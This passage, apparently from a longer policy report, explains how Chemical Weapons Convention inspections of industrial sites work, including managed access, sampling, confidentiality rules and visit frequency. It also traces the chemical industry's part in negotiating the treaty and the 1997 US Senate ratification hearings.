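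At a phosgene plant, inspectors work out a mass balance for the previous calendar year and the current year to date. At a plant that makes only unlisted chemicals, they confirm the total amount produced and check that no Schedule 1 chemicals are present. In both cases, the company gets five days' notice to find the right records and staff. The notice makes the visit less disruptive, but it makes inspectors less likely to see anything the owner wants to hide.

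### Protecting trade secrets

A visit like this could reveal a company's recipes, costs and customers. This risk worried chemical firms and later contributed to warnings in the US Senate about industrial spying. The treaty protects companies by limiting what inspectors can see and take away, who they are and how often they come.

A facility agreement sets out how inspections of a particular site will work. The government and the OPCW negotiate it from a standard model, and it can specify which areas inspectors will visit and how they will handle samples and records. Schedule 1 facilities must have one. Under the Verification Annex, each Schedule 2 site should also have one within 90 days of its first inspection, unless the government and the OPCW agree that it is unnecessary. For Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals, there is an agreement only if the inspected country asks for one.

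During the visit, a company can negotiate limits on what the inspectors may see, an arrangement called managed access. Staff may cover equipment unrelated to the inspection, clear away unrelated papers and log off computers. The company may let only one or two inspectors into a sensitive area. It can also offer random selective access, in which the inspectors choose a few documents or a single building to examine instead of seeing everything. Because the company does not know in advance what they will pick, a small selection can still provide some assurance.

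The ink maker must still show that it is complying with the treaty. If it covered a reactor, it would need to convince the inspectors in some other way that the reactor was not making a prohibited chemical. The UK National Authority advises firms to use these measures sparingly, because routine use makes inspectors suspicious and leads to more questions.

Sampling could expose even more, since a full chemical analysis of an ink would reveal much of its formula. The inspectors' instrument separates a sample into its components and compares them with a reference library, the OPCW Central Analytical Database. The instrument's software has a restricted mode that reports only the matches, so inspectors can learn that a sample contains no listed chemical without learning what it does contain. However, in this mode they will not recognise a dangerous chemical that is missing from the library. Member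 governments control what goes into the library. The OPCW's *Report of the 109th Session of the Executive Council* (2025) records decisions on new data for listed chemicals and for unlisted ones that are relevant to the treaty.

The Convention's Confidentiality Annex covers information after it reaches The Hague. It requires the OPCW to ask for no more than it needs, to classify information by sensitivity, and to show it only to staff who need it for their work. Employees sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. If an employee leaks a secret, the Director-General can discipline them and, in a serious case, waive their immunity from prosecution. A special commission considers breaches that involve both a State Party and the OPCW. Under the annex, the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, so a company that lost a valuable secret could not expect compensation from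 it.

Hackers may now be a bigger danger to these secrets than inspectors are. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that the organisation's systems blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails in about five months, and describes targeted attacks that could have given intruders access to confidential information. The rules on what inspectors may copy also limit this danger, because hackers who break into the OPCW's systems in The Hague cannot steal information that stayed at the plant.

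Governments can also reject individual inspectors. The OPCW sends each State Party a list of proposed inspectors, and the government has 30 days to reject any of them, with or without a reason. It can also object to someone later, but it can't remove a person from a team after receiving notice of an inspection, because that would let it delay the visit. Only the government has this right, so the ink maker would have to raise any concerns about an inspector with the National Authority.

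No Schedule 2, Schedule 3 or unlisted-chemical site may receive more than two routine inspections in a calendar year. The limit reassures companies but makes little practical difference. In 2024 the OPCW inspected 200 industrial sites, each only once.

### How many sites the OPCW visits

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024 and 200 in 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the 2025 visits were to plants that make unlisted chemicals.

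| Type of site | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 42 | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Unlisted discrete organic chemicals | 137 | 130 |
| Total | 200 | 200 |

In 2014, States Parties set an annual target of 241 inspections. The OPCW cut the number during the COVID-19 pandemic and has been slow to restore it. The OPCW (2025) budgeted for 210 inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027. It allotted €33.2 million of its €82.9 million budget for 2026 to verification, which covers work on chemical weapons themselves, such as old munitions, as well as industry inspections.

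India objected to how slowly inspection numbers were recovering. In *Agenda 10(e)*, a statement on the draft budget, it argued that the OPCW could afford 241 inspections in 2026 without increasing its budget, and that this would only restore the earlier level. States Parties kept the number at 210.

In March 2026 the OPCW warned that it might not be able to complete the year's planned inspections because of worsening security, higher travel costs and restrictions in several countries. It was still slightly ahead of schedule then, with 45 visits made by 10 March. Another problem is that most governments do not pay their contributions on time. In October 2025 the OPCW had to use up its cash reserve, which covers only about five weeks of work even when full.

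### How often a site can expect a visit

The calculation below estimates how long an average British site waits for an inspection. It divides the number of declarations by the number of inspections, using yearly totals from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero for 2016 to 2025. The result is approximate because one organisation can have several sites.

| Type of site in Britain | Yearly declarations, 2016–2025 | Inspections, 2016–2025 | Average gap between visits |
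|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 10 | 5 | 2 years |
| Schedule 2 | 105 | 11 | About 10 years |
| Schedule 3 | 36 | 0 | No visits since 2012 |
| Unlisted discrete organic chemicals | 773 | 40 | About 19 years |

The UK National Authority tells companies to expect a Schedule 2 inspection every three to four years. The table shows a longer gap partly because it includes organisations that must declare but are too small for routine inspection, and partly because the pandemic reduced the number of visits. The ink maker is above the inspection threshold, so it should expect inspectors more often than once a decade.

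Schedule 1 sites in other countries probably go about as long between inspections as those in Britain. The 24 States Parties that filed plans for 2026 each have at least one facility, and there are 11 inspections a year, so the average gap is at least two years.

How often inspectors visit plants that make unlisted chemicals depends heavily on the country, because the treaty caps each country's yearly inspections of Schedule 3 and unlisted-chemical sites. A country with 20 such sites can receive at most four inspections a year, so the average site could be inspected every five years. A country with 1,000 sites can receive at most 20, so the average site would wait at least 50 years between inspections.

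### Risk or geography

The treaty does not say how the OPCW should weigh a fair geographical spread against what it knows about each plant, and governments have long disagreed about this. Developing countries with growing chemical industries have tended to want inspections to follow the treaty's ranking, with most of the effort going to Schedules 1 and 2. Western governments have tended to want more visits to flexible plants that make unlisted chemicals, because someone could convert those plants to weapons production.

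The OPCW inspects plants that make unlisted chemicals most often, but its inspections of Schedule 2 sites take longer on average. In 2024, plants that make unlisted chemicals received 69 per cent of industry inspections and 51 per cent of inspectors' time, while Schedule 2 sites received 21 per cent of the inspections and 34 per cent of the time. The 200 inspections in 2025 took place in 39 countries, an average of about five per country.

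Leaving part of the selection to chance makes sense. Declarations for unlisted chemicals are so brief that the OPCW has little information for judging a plant's risk, and random selection means that no owner can be sure of avoiding a visit. The cap on visits per country is harder to defend on grounds of risk, since a flexible plant is just as dangerous in a country that has hundreds of others.

Neither approach helps with an undeclared site, because routine inspectors choose only from the list of plants that governments give them. In November 2025, the OPCW counted 62 States Parties that had only part of the legislation the treaty requires, or none.

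### Challenge inspections

Any State Party that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection of any place in that country, including a military base or an undeclared factory. The inspected government cannot refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members (31 of 41) vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope.

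Unlike a routine inspection, which checks a declaration, a challenge inspection investigates an accusation. The team is larger and may work around the clock for up to 84 hours. The country receives only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land, but its government can then negotiate over the boundary of the area they will inspect. Under the Verification Annex, it has up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country to let them in. In the meantime, the inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site.

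Managed access also applies here, and matters more because the site may hold military secrets unrelated to chemicals. The government can cover equipment and restrict entry to certain rooms, but it must then make every reasonable effort to answer the accusation in another way.

As of October 2025, more than 28 years after the treaty took effect, no government had requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW. The organisation still trains for one, and the Director-General reports regularly on whether it is ready. Several governments, including Britain's, have held practice inspections.

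A request carries political risks. The accusing government has to tell the other members what it suspects, may have to reveal how it got its information, and could face a retaliatory request. If the inspectors found nothing, the accused country could claim that they had cleared it. The first request would be a bigger step because no government has ever made one, so others would treat it as extraordinary.

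Governments have preferred a milder procedure, asking another country for an explanation through the Executive Council. In June 2025 Mauritania, Chad and Benin used this procedure to question Sudan about allegations that chemical weapons had been used in its civil war. Sudan replied within weeks, and the four countries continued to discuss the matter under the Council's supervision. The OPCW said in March 2026 that it had received no sufficiently substantiated request to do more, and that its staff had no authority to act on their own initiative.

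## How chemical companies came to help write the treaty, 1925 to 1992

Chemical companies helped design many of the inspection rules that now apply to them. Sixty years earlier, some US firms that had made poison gas during the First World War lobbied the Senate against a much weaker treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned only the use of chemical weapons. The lobbying succeeded, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, and the United States did not ratify the Protocol until 1975.

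By then the industry was no longer the main obstacle. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, recalled in testimony printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Ban Negotiation Issues* (1992) that the committee held the Protocol back for more than four years after the government sent it to the Senate in 1970. The committee did so because the government insisted that the ban did not cover tear gas and herbicides. American forces had used both in Vietnam, and one of the herbicides did lasting damage to the reputation of the companies that made it.

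### How weapons work became a liability

In the 1960s the US chemical industry still promoted military spending on chemical warfare, though the work was a tiny part of its business. Companies appear to have received about $37 million of that spending, at a time when the industry's products were worth $27.7 billion a year.

The Vietnam War made military work much more damaging to a company's reputation. Dow Chemical made napalm, and students held hundreds of demonstrations when its recruiters visited American campuses in 1966 and 1967. Veterans later sued seven companies over Agent Orange, a herbicide contaminated with a highly toxic by-product. Monsanto's share of the settlement was about $83 million, or 46 per cent.

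Civilian disasters added to the damage. In the 1970s, residents of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, found they were living on chemical waste buried by a subsidiary of Occidental Petroleum. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.

The industry's main trade body, soon renamed the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), began to support a worldwide ban on chemical weapons in 1978. Its members owned more than 90 per cent of US chemical production capacity. The Office of Technology Assessment gives three reasons for the decision. American companies no longer made chemical weapons, so they had no sales to lose. They preferred to help shape a treaty rather than have governments present them with a finished one. They also expected the public to think better of them for supporting a ban, and much worse for opposing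 it.

Some companies later turned down government weapons business. In the 1980s the US Army planned a new generation of binary weapons, which are shells and bombs that keep two less toxic ingredients apart until firing. The Army needed to buy one ingredient, now listed in Schedule 3 of the Convention, from commercial suppliers. In 1990 American producers refused to sell it. One of them was the chemical subsidiary of Occidental, which was still dealing with the toxic waste at Love Canal. The government tried to force Occidental to sell, then gave up.

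In May 1990 the United States offered to stop making binary weapons. In an article published alongside Cooper's *Inspections on Request* (1990), Johan Molander, the deputy head of Sweden's delegation in Geneva, attributed the offer to combined pressure from Congress, industry and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The companies' refusal was therefore one cause among several, but it shows that their support for a ban went beyond public statements.

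### Support with conditions

Some contact between industry and arms control experts began earlier. Trapp (2012), in *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes visits to chemical plants in West Germany, the United States and Sweden in the late 1970s. Pugwash, an international movement of scientists concerned with disarmament, organised them. Its meetings let diplomats and company experts discuss problems that were not ready for formal negotiation. In 1991 Pugwash and a Swedish peace research institute published a study of how inspectors could track thiodiglycol, the ink solvent and mustard gas precursor.

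Most companies became involved later. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer 1990), a guide for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, dates the industry's interest to 1986 and 1987, when the talks sped up and a treaty suddenly looked possible. On 12 October 1987 the CMA's board formally adopted a policy of working for the treaty. The association set up a working group of senior executives from ten large companies, who met regularly with US officials. The group's chairman, Will Carpenter, was a vice president at Monsanto, which had paid the largest share of the Agent Orange settlement.

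The board's support came with conditions. It urged the US government to press for protection of confidential business information. It also opposed extending the inspections negotiators were then planning, and argued that no system of routine inspection could be foolproof. Less than four years later, the association asked for inspections to cover many more plants.

Cefic, the European trade association, took a similar position in a December 1987 statement, and the Japan Chemical Industry Association also expressed similar views. Most of the associations offered advice on how to run inspections, report data and keep company information secret. From 1987, company experts from North America, Western Europe and Japan met in Switzerland, and industry representatives met several times with the negotiators in Geneva.

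Bernauer calls the industry's support a hard choice, because the treaty would bring extra work, costs and some risk of losing trade secrets. He also points out that governments stood to gain, because companies that helped settle the rules in Geneva would have fewer reasons to oppose the treaty when it reached national parliaments.

### The scandals over Iraq and Libya

While trade associations were offering their help, several European companies were suspected of supplying chemical weapons programmes. In December 1988 the West German government reported to parliament on a criminal investigation into five firms. Prosecutors suspected them of illegally selling Iraq chemicals and equipment for making chemical weapons, according to a chronology in the *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (May 1989), a quarterly from the Federation of American Scientists Fund.

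A second scandal broke on 1 January 1989, when *The New York Times*, citing unnamed US officials, reported that the West German company Imhausen-Chemie had played a central part in designing a suspected chemical weapons factory at Rabta in Libya. Libya said the factory was for medicines. German finance officials at first found no grounds to suspect illegal exports. This angered American commentators, who accused the West German government of ignoring warnings from its own and foreign intelligence services. A German newspaper reported that firms from Austria, East Germany, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland had also worked on the plant, but gave no source.

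Governments responded by tightening export controls. West Germany amended its law on weapons of war. In July 1989 a British minister, William Waldegrave, told Parliament that Britain and other producing countries had imposed controls on chemical exports until they could agree on a verified ban (Hansard, 1989). Many of these countries coordinated their lists through the Australia Group, an informal body that then had 19 members. In December 1988 the group had added a ninth chemical to the list that every member agreed to control, and lengthened its warning list from 32 chemicals to 35. A conference in Brussels in March 1990 focused on the problems of putting such controls into practice (Vrije Universiteit Brussel and GRIP, *Chemical Weapons Proliferation*, 1991).

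The scandals gave honest companies two reasons to want a treaty. Buyers and the public could not easily tell them from the firms under investigation, and each new case led governments to restrict more of the honest companies' trade.

### The Canberra conference

The largest meeting between governments and the industry began as an American and Australian response to this trade. In March 1989 the US Secretary of State, James Baker, announced that Australia would host a conference on international trade in precursors and weapons-related technology.

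Many developing countries disliked the idea because they saw export controls as a way for rich countries to keep useful technology from them, and some might have boycotted the event. Ahmad Kamal, Pakistan's ambassador in Geneva, set out the wider complaint in the *Bulletin*. He feared a treaty that would treat developed countries as responsible owners of chemical technology and developing countries as irresponsible ones, and would then be used as an excuse to deny developing countries ordinary chemical plants.

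The organisers changed the subject of the conference, and by June 1989 Australia was presenting it as support for the treaty talks. In August the Group of 21, a bloc of non-aligned countries at the Conference on Disarmament, warned the organisers not to use the meeting to promote export controls.

The Government-Industry Conference Against Chemical Weapons opened in Canberra on 18 September 1989. About 400 delegates came from more than 60 countries, and the companies represented had about 95 per cent of the world's chemical production capacity. Bob Hawke, the Australian prime minister, told them in his *Speech at Opening Dinner Government/Industry Conference Against Chemical Weapons* (1989) that the industry had "nothing to fear, and much to gain" from a treaty. He argued that lawful businesses were more likely to come under suspicion, and honest traders more likely to face discrimination,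 without one.

The industry representatives issued a joint statement promising "to work actively with governments to achieve a global ban on chemical weapons". Tom Reynolds, Australia's chief industry delegate, said that the world's chemical industry had never before made a joint statement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*. Producers had previously disagreed about inspections. The last difficulty was winning over delegates from developing countries, who worried that a ban would hold back their economies. In the final statement, the representatives called for a treaty that would protect free and non-discriminatory trade in chemicals and technology, which both those countries and exporters wanted.

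The pledge was not binding. The parties to it included Iran and Iraq, despite Iraq's recent chemical attacks, and European industries linked to the Libyan project. Libya and Syria did not take part. The pledge was still useful because negotiators learned from it that the companies they proposed to inspect would not try to stop the treaty.

The conference also led to more lasting arrangements. Several national associations said they had set up, or would soon set up, systems to police their members' sales. The CMA announced a voluntary programme under which 175 companies would review their export procedures, keep records of sensitive sales and report suspicious orders to the government. The industry also created an international forum of associations from the United States, Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia and Britain, which met regularly in Geneva to advise the negotiators.

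The Office of Technology Assessment credits the forum with several provisions that protect business information and limit how much inspectors can see, including the confidentiality rules for plant visits. Carpenter said the industry had managed "to bring the diplomats to reality" about what would make the treaty technically sound. ICCA, the industry's international trade body, says companies saw themselves in the negotiations as partners of governments as well as subjects of inspection.

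### Practising inspections

Governments and companies also tested the draft rules at real sites. In a national trial inspection, a government tested the proposed procedures on its own territory, usually at a working chemical plant. Australia was one of the first to do this. According to the archive CBW Events, the country submitted a paper on an Australian trial to the Geneva talks in June 1986.

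By December 1988, 14 countries had carried out a trial or were preparing one. They included the United States, West Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union, which held its trial later that month at a chemical plant in Dzerzhinsk. The practice spread beyond the large industrial powers. A Conference on Disarmament index of documents from 1990 lists a report on a trial in Egypt, a country that never signed the finished treaty. In the United States, CMA members had hosted five trials by May 1992, most at commercial plants.

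The trials covered different kinds of work. Canada's second trial, reported in August 1990, took place at a Merck Frosst pharmaceutical site in Quebec. Its organisers focused more on the use and blending of a model Schedule 2 chemical than on its production, and examined how inspectors' methods would affect confidential business information. That question mattered to many firms outside basic chemical manufacturing, because Schedule 2 inspections cover users as well as makers.

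The best-documented lessons come from Britain's practice challenge inspections, mainly at sensitive government sites. In the early ones, Cooper writes, the hosts made the inspectors negotiate for every extra bit of access. Inspectors who had argued their way into a building sometimes found it empty, which made them more suspicious and demanding. By trying to hide as much as possible, the hosts had made it harder to protect the few things that were really secret.

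The British then tried a different method at an air force base that stored nuclear weapons. They let the inspectors choose 20 per cent of the visible storage bunkers to enter. Staff covered sensitive features in those bunkers before the inspectors went in, while the inspectors checked that nobody carried anything out. The inspectors could not learn how many nuclear weapons the base held, but hiding chemical weapons there would have been risky because the inspectors could choose any of the visible bunkers.

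At a site that made nuclear weapon components, the hosts divided one building into about 40 zones and again let inspectors choose up to 20 per cent of them to inspect. This method, called random selective access, is now one option for a company that wants to protect trade secrets during a routine visit.

The trials changed the British government's position as well as its methods. After six of them, a British minister told the Conference on Disarmament that Britain could allow access to any site in the country for a challenge inspection. France was more cautious after its first practice challenge inspection, held at an army ammunition depot in June 1990. The depot was not particularly sensitive, and France called for more trials in its report.

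A practice inspection could show that inspectors and hosts were able to work together without giving away secrets. It was a weaker test of whether inspectors would catch a government determined to cheat, because hosts who volunteered had no violation to hide.

### The 1991 proposal to inspect more plants

The draft treaty's routine inspections covered only plants that made or used listed chemicals above certain amounts. Molander noted in 1990 that other plants might be able to produce chemical warfare agents but would go undeclared and uninspected. Western and East European governments, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, wanted some form of occasional inspection for these plants, which might be chosen from national registers of capable factories.

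They could not agree among themselves on how it would work, and many non-aligned countries, supported by China, refused to discuss it. Pakistan told the conference that the plan could let the future inspectorate start "disguised challenge inspections". Molander suspected that some of this resistance was retaliation against Western governments, which had given little ground on matters important to developing countries, such as help for victims of a chemical attack and access to technology.

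In June 1991 the CMA and its foreign counterparts backed wider coverage, urging negotiators to make every plant that could produce chemical warfare agents or their precursors subject to random inspection, whatever it was currently making. In return, they wanted procedures to protect legitimate business secrets.

The industry had opposed wider inspections in 1987, but this request made commercial sense. Plants making dual-use chemicals were mainly in Western countries, so a system limited to those plants would have fallen mostly on Western companies. If inspectors made 100 visits a year, each plant would be visited every five years on average under rules covering 500 plants, but only every 50 years under rules covering 5,000 plants worldwide. With the wider coverage, many more of the visits would also be to competitors' factories.

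Wider coverage also helped security, because a government could no longer count on avoiding routine inspection by making chemical agents in an ordinary factory that had never handled a listed chemical.

The US government favoured the idea at first. Then officials realised that it would open several highly sensitive military facilities to routine international inspection, because those facilities produced or stored chemicals that the treaty controlled. American negotiators therefore narrowed the definition of the plants it would cover. Some developing countries also wanted a narrower definition, to protect their young chemical industries.

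US negotiators often cited the industry's worries about trade secrets, but according to the Office of Technology Assessment, protecting national security information was a much greater problem in the talks. The American retreat fits this pattern, since the companies were willing to accept more inspection than their government was.

In 1992 the chairman of the negotiations had to find a compromise between three camps, which he described in a Conference on Disarmament note. One camp wanted a "deep and narrow" system, with thorough inspections of a few kinds of plant. Another wanted a "broad and shallow" one, with lighter inspections of many kinds. The third wanted the system to cover only plants that made listed chemicals. The chairman's compromise, which became part of the treaty, was to require brief declarations from plants making unlisted organic chemicals and to delay their inspections.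 He also let States Parties change the plan in the treaty's third year, when they would have some experience with it.

The final treaty covered many more plants than the early drafts but fewer than the industry had suggested. It also selects plants by a cruder test, mainly how much they produce, whereas the companies had proposed selecting them by what they were capable of making. A site that makes 150 tonnes of unlisted chemicals a year is therefore exempt from routine inspection even if its equipment is very adaptable, while a larger site with less adaptable equipment may be subject to it.

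Walker, a former British official who worked on the treaty for 35 years, writes in *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention Negotiations and Implementation* (2024) that covering every relevant site was not practically or politically possible. Negotiators relied on challenge inspections for the rest. No government has ever requested one, so the plants that the 1991 proposal would have added have had no international inspections unless they met the tonnage test.

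### Why the companies supported a ban

The industry changed its position in stages, and an explanation that fits one stage may not fit another. Much of the evidence about its motives comes from the industry itself. For example, the Office of Technology Assessment's account of why the CMA wanted to influence the treaty relies on an essay by Kyle Olson, who had been the association's spokesman at Canberra.

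The lack of a weapons business to protect only partly explains why companies helped write the treaty. It accounts well for the contrast between the 1920s, when some firms had recently made poison gas, and 1978, when US firms no longer did. But a company with nothing to lose from a ban could have ignored it, so the lack of weapons sales does not explain why executives spent years travelling to Geneva or accepted inspections that would cost them money. Companies also still had some opportunity to sell, since Occidental and others turned down a willing buyer in 1990.

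The wish to influence the text explains why companies travelled to the talks. They became much more active when a treaty began to look likely, and they obtained rules that protected their secrets. This motive explains less well why they endorsed the treaty, since an industry can also take part in negotiations to weaken or block an agreement, as American firms had tried to block the Geneva Protocol. It is also hard to explain their involvement as early as 1978 this way, because the talks were then making so little progress that companies had no urgent need to defend themselves against the result.

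Concern for their reputation helps explain why companies supported the treaty instead of obstructing it. Political scientists who study regulation have argued that an industry may back rules that look expensive if they repair its image and so protect its long-term profits. The Vietnam War had damaged the image of American chemical companies, and the firms with the worst publicity were prominent in the shift towards support. Monsanto supplied the chairman of the CMA's working group, and Occidental refused to supply the Army.

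Concern for reputation only partly fits the timing. Bhopal and the Agent Orange settlement came years after the CMA first supported a ban, so they can explain its growing commitment but not the original decision. European and Japanese associations took much the same position without their members having made Agent Orange, although the Iraqi and Libyan scandals later hurt the reputation of European firms. Reputation also explains little about the 1991 proposal, because the public would probably have given companies as much credit for supporting a treaty with narrow inspections. Few people outside the industry knew which plants the draft covered.

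Export controls gave companies a more direct financial motive to support the treaty. By 1989 governments were adding to their lists of restricted chemicals, and a treaty offered another way to reassure those governments about foreign buyers. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that bringing US controls into line with the treaty could eventually free some trade between members, which would give American companies a strong incentive to support it. The Canberra statement's demand for non-discriminatory trade also suggests this motive.

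This motive cannot explain the 1978 decision, which came before the controls of the 1980s. The reward was also uncertain, because in June 1992 governments were still arguing over whether treaty members would have to drop their separate export controls against one another. The Office of Technology Assessment expected any relaxation to take several years. Meanwhile, the treaty would add its own restrictions on sales to non-members.

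The best explanation for the 1991 proposal is that the industry wanted competitors treated equally, which would explain why it asked for more inspection. The wider rules it proposed may also have favored the large companies that led the CMA over their smaller rivals. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the treaty's reporting duties would add little to the paperwork of large firms but would burden small ones more. There is no direct evidence that the CMA intended this effect.

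The companies' desire for equal burdens does not explain why they accepted any burden, because a treaty without inspections would also have treated them equally. By 1991, a treaty without inspections was no longer realistic. Governments had already agreed in principle to inspect plants that handled the listed chemicals, and many of those plants belonged to the CMA's members and their Western counterparts. The open question was how many other companies would have to share the inspections.

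## The 1997 fight over ratification in the United States Senate

The United States signed the Convention in January 1993, and President Bill Clinton sent it to the Senate that November. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. The Senate planned to vote in September 1996, but the treaty's supporters postponed the vote because they were not sure of winning, according to the Congressional Research Service brief *Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bowman, 2003). Days before the planned vote, Dick Cheney, Donald Rumsfeld, Caspar Weinberger and dozens of other former officials and officers had urged the Senate to reject the treaty.

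Meanwhile, enough other countries ratified the Convention for it to take effect on 29 April 1997, with or without the United States. If the Senate missed that date, the United States would have no seat on the OPCW's Executive Council when the organisation began work. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, accused the Clinton administration of arranging the deadline to stampede the Senate. The head of the US arms control agency accused Helms of blocking the treaty to win unrelated changes, such as reform of the United Nations.

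Helms held a last round of committee hearings in April 1997. On 8 April, three former defence secretaries argued that nobody could verify the treaty. On 15 April, eight witnesses discussed how it would affect American business. Only two, CMA president Frederick Webber and Commerce Department under secretary William Reinsch, spoke for ratification.

### How many firms the treaty would reach

Webber described an industry that sold more than $365 billion of chemicals a year, exported more than $60 billion and employed about 1.1 million people. Its companies had helped write the inspection rules. They had also tested the rules in seven full trial inspections, according to *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention* (Remillard, 1997). Webber told the senators that only about 200 American facilities would have to both file reports and accept inspections, and that CMA members owned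 most of them.

Reinsch estimated that about 2,000 plant sites would have to file declarations. More than 90 per cent of them made only unlisted organic chemicals, and he brought the committee the three-page form they would file. The first page asked for the company's name and address, the second for the plant's location and a contact, and the third for a tick beside its production range. About 140 firms that handled listed chemicals would have to complete longer forms. Reinsch expected inspectors to visit about 40 American commercial sites a year.

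Webber's figure of 200 was accurate only for the treaty's first three years. After that, plants making more than 200 tonnes of unlisted chemicals would also be open to inspection, which could bring the number of sites with both duties much closer to Reinsch's 2,000.

Helms objected that the CMA spoke for just 191 companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses and perhaps 8,000, most of which had never heard of it. He also distrusted the government's estimate of how many facilities the treaty would cover because it kept falling, from more than 11,200 in 1993 to 6,300 in October 1994, 3,000 in May 1996 and 2,000 by the time of the debate.

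Joseph Biden, the committee's senior Democrat, answered with a letter from two administration officials. They explained that many firms had turned out to be below the reporting thresholds, and that the OPCW would exempt whole industries, such as plastics and brewing. The explanation was reasonable, but the numbers were still uncertain. Governments had yet to approve some of the exemptions, and Helms pointed out that only 668 American facilities had so far told the government they expected to have duties under the treaty.

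Helms was right that many companies did not understand the treaty, but some of those that complained expected a heavier burden than it would impose. Wayne Spears, whose company made plastic pipe fittings and employed 1,100 people, said he would not go ahead with a large expansion while he was unsure what the treaty would require. Biden replied that the company would not be inspected at all, which was true of routine inspections. Ultramar Diamond Shamrock, an oil refiner, wrote that compliance could cost it $500,000 a year, saying it would have to report chemicals such as chlorine, ammonia and sulfuric acid. None of these is on a Schedule or is an organic chemical.

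### Large firms and small ones

Rumsfeld, who had run a large pharmaceutical company, suggested at the 8 April hearing why the CMA supported the convention. He said big companies can cope with new rules because they have lawyers, Washington offices and time to wait for answers from officials, and he argued that this ability works as "sort of a barrier to entry" against smaller firms. The publisher Steve Forbes made the same argument a week later, adding that large companies often welcome regulation because it hinders new competitors.

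Supporters replied that many small firms wanted the treaty too. Webber said a third of the CMA's members had annual sales below $100 million. The Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 260 members were typically small businesses, also backed ratification. When a senator claimed that the National Federation of Independent Business was opposed, one of its vice presidents called this "100% incorrect" and said its members would not be affected, according to the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Business backs the CWC*.

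Kevin Kearns, who represented about 1,000 mostly family-owned companies, dismissed the federation's view as irrelevant. He said most of the federation's members were businesses such as luncheonettes and insurance agencies, which had no reason to worry about a chemical treaty. His own members were mid-sized manufacturers.

The two sides also disagreed about how burdensome the paperwork would be. The Commerce Department estimated that a form would take 2.5 to 9 hours per chemical. Kearns answered that a company might first spend hundreds of hours finding out whether it used any of the chemicals, because a mistake could bring a fine of up to $50,000. Helms cited companies' own estimates, which ranged from $1,500–$2,000 for two small makers of unlisted chemicals to $250,000 for a large diversified firm. Going by those figures, a small company would spend little on the forms, though it would have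 fewer people to fill them in.

Estimates of inspection costs varied even more. Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Texas firm with about 200 employees, guessed that a visit might cost up to $50,000, based on inspections by the US Environmental Protection Agency. Kearns put the range at $10,000 to $500,000. Sterling Chemicals wrote that it would need at least $200,000 to $300,000 to prepare for and complete a visit, although another of its executives had just signed the CMA's letter in favour of the treaty. Supporters argued that nobody had reliable figures, according to *Important Questions Remain* (1997), a paper by the Senate's Republican Policy Committee.

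Rumsfeld's argument was strongest for firms like Dixie. The treaty exempts plants that make small quantities, but some small companies make too much to qualify. Biden said he did not know many "mom-and-pop businesses" that made 200 tonnes of chemicals a year, but a firm with a few hundred employees could easily make that much.

### Trade secrets

Dixie made no listed chemicals, and Johnson said its declaration would not be unduly burdensome. He was more worried about what an inspector might learn from looking at a reactor. The temperature, pressure, catalyst, ingredients and reaction time would together reveal how Dixie made a product.

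He explained why this mattered less to the largest companies. Makers of bulk chemicals often use processes that anyone can license or read about, and compete through the size and location of their plants. A specialty firm makes small batches by methods it developed itself, which are its main advantage over competitors. The CMA's confidence about trade secrets might therefore not apply to companies like Dixie.

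Reinsch replied that Dixie would face no routine inspections for at least three years. After that, his department would help the company draw up an agreement with the inspectors to keep them away from sensitive equipment. Biden added that the treaty allowed at most 20 inspections a year among roughly 1,900 American sites like Dixie's. At that rate, an average site would be inspected about once every 95 years.

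Johnson asked whether the OPCW could raise the limit of 20. Biden first said that any increase would need the Senate's approval, then admitted he might be wrong. In a letter the following month, he told Johnson that the Executive Council could in theory raise the limit, but that the United States would have a seat on the council and would oppose an increase. Dixie's best protection was therefore the small chance of a visit, and the company had no guarantee that the chance would stay small.

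Helms also quoted Will Carpenter, the Monsanto executive who had led the CMA's work on the treaty. In 1989 Carpenter had said a good treaty would mean "significant losses of information that we consider confidential". Webber replied that negotiators had since added the protections the industry wanted and that Carpenter now strongly supported the treaty.

Kathleen Bailey, of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, described a different danger, that inspectors could learn secrets from samples taken outside a plant's buildings. In a US government mock inspection, a team collected soil and water near buildings where a plant made rocket propellant. From these samples, the team learned the general type of propellant and some of its classified ingredients. In a similar exercise at an industrial chemical plant, samples from outside the buildings revealed the product and some details of how the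 plant made it.

The propellant test was weaker evidence about the treaty than it first appeared. The team had combined several methods of analysis, and the chemist who reported the results noted that many would be irrelevant to the treaty's inspections. The test at the industrial plant was closer to a real inspection because it used only the type of instrument that OPCW inspectors carry.

Reinsch said the Defense Department had developed procedures for escorts to control what the instrument revealed, and that managed access would protect sensitive areas. Bailey answered that closing a building would not help if the evidence was in the soil outside, or if an inspector secretly took a sample away. Reinsch's measures could limit what an honest inspector learned but were a weaker defence against a spy. Biden replied that a hostile government would find it hard to place a spy on the team, because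 it could not put its own inspector on a team it had requested and would need another country's help.

### Searches and the Constitution

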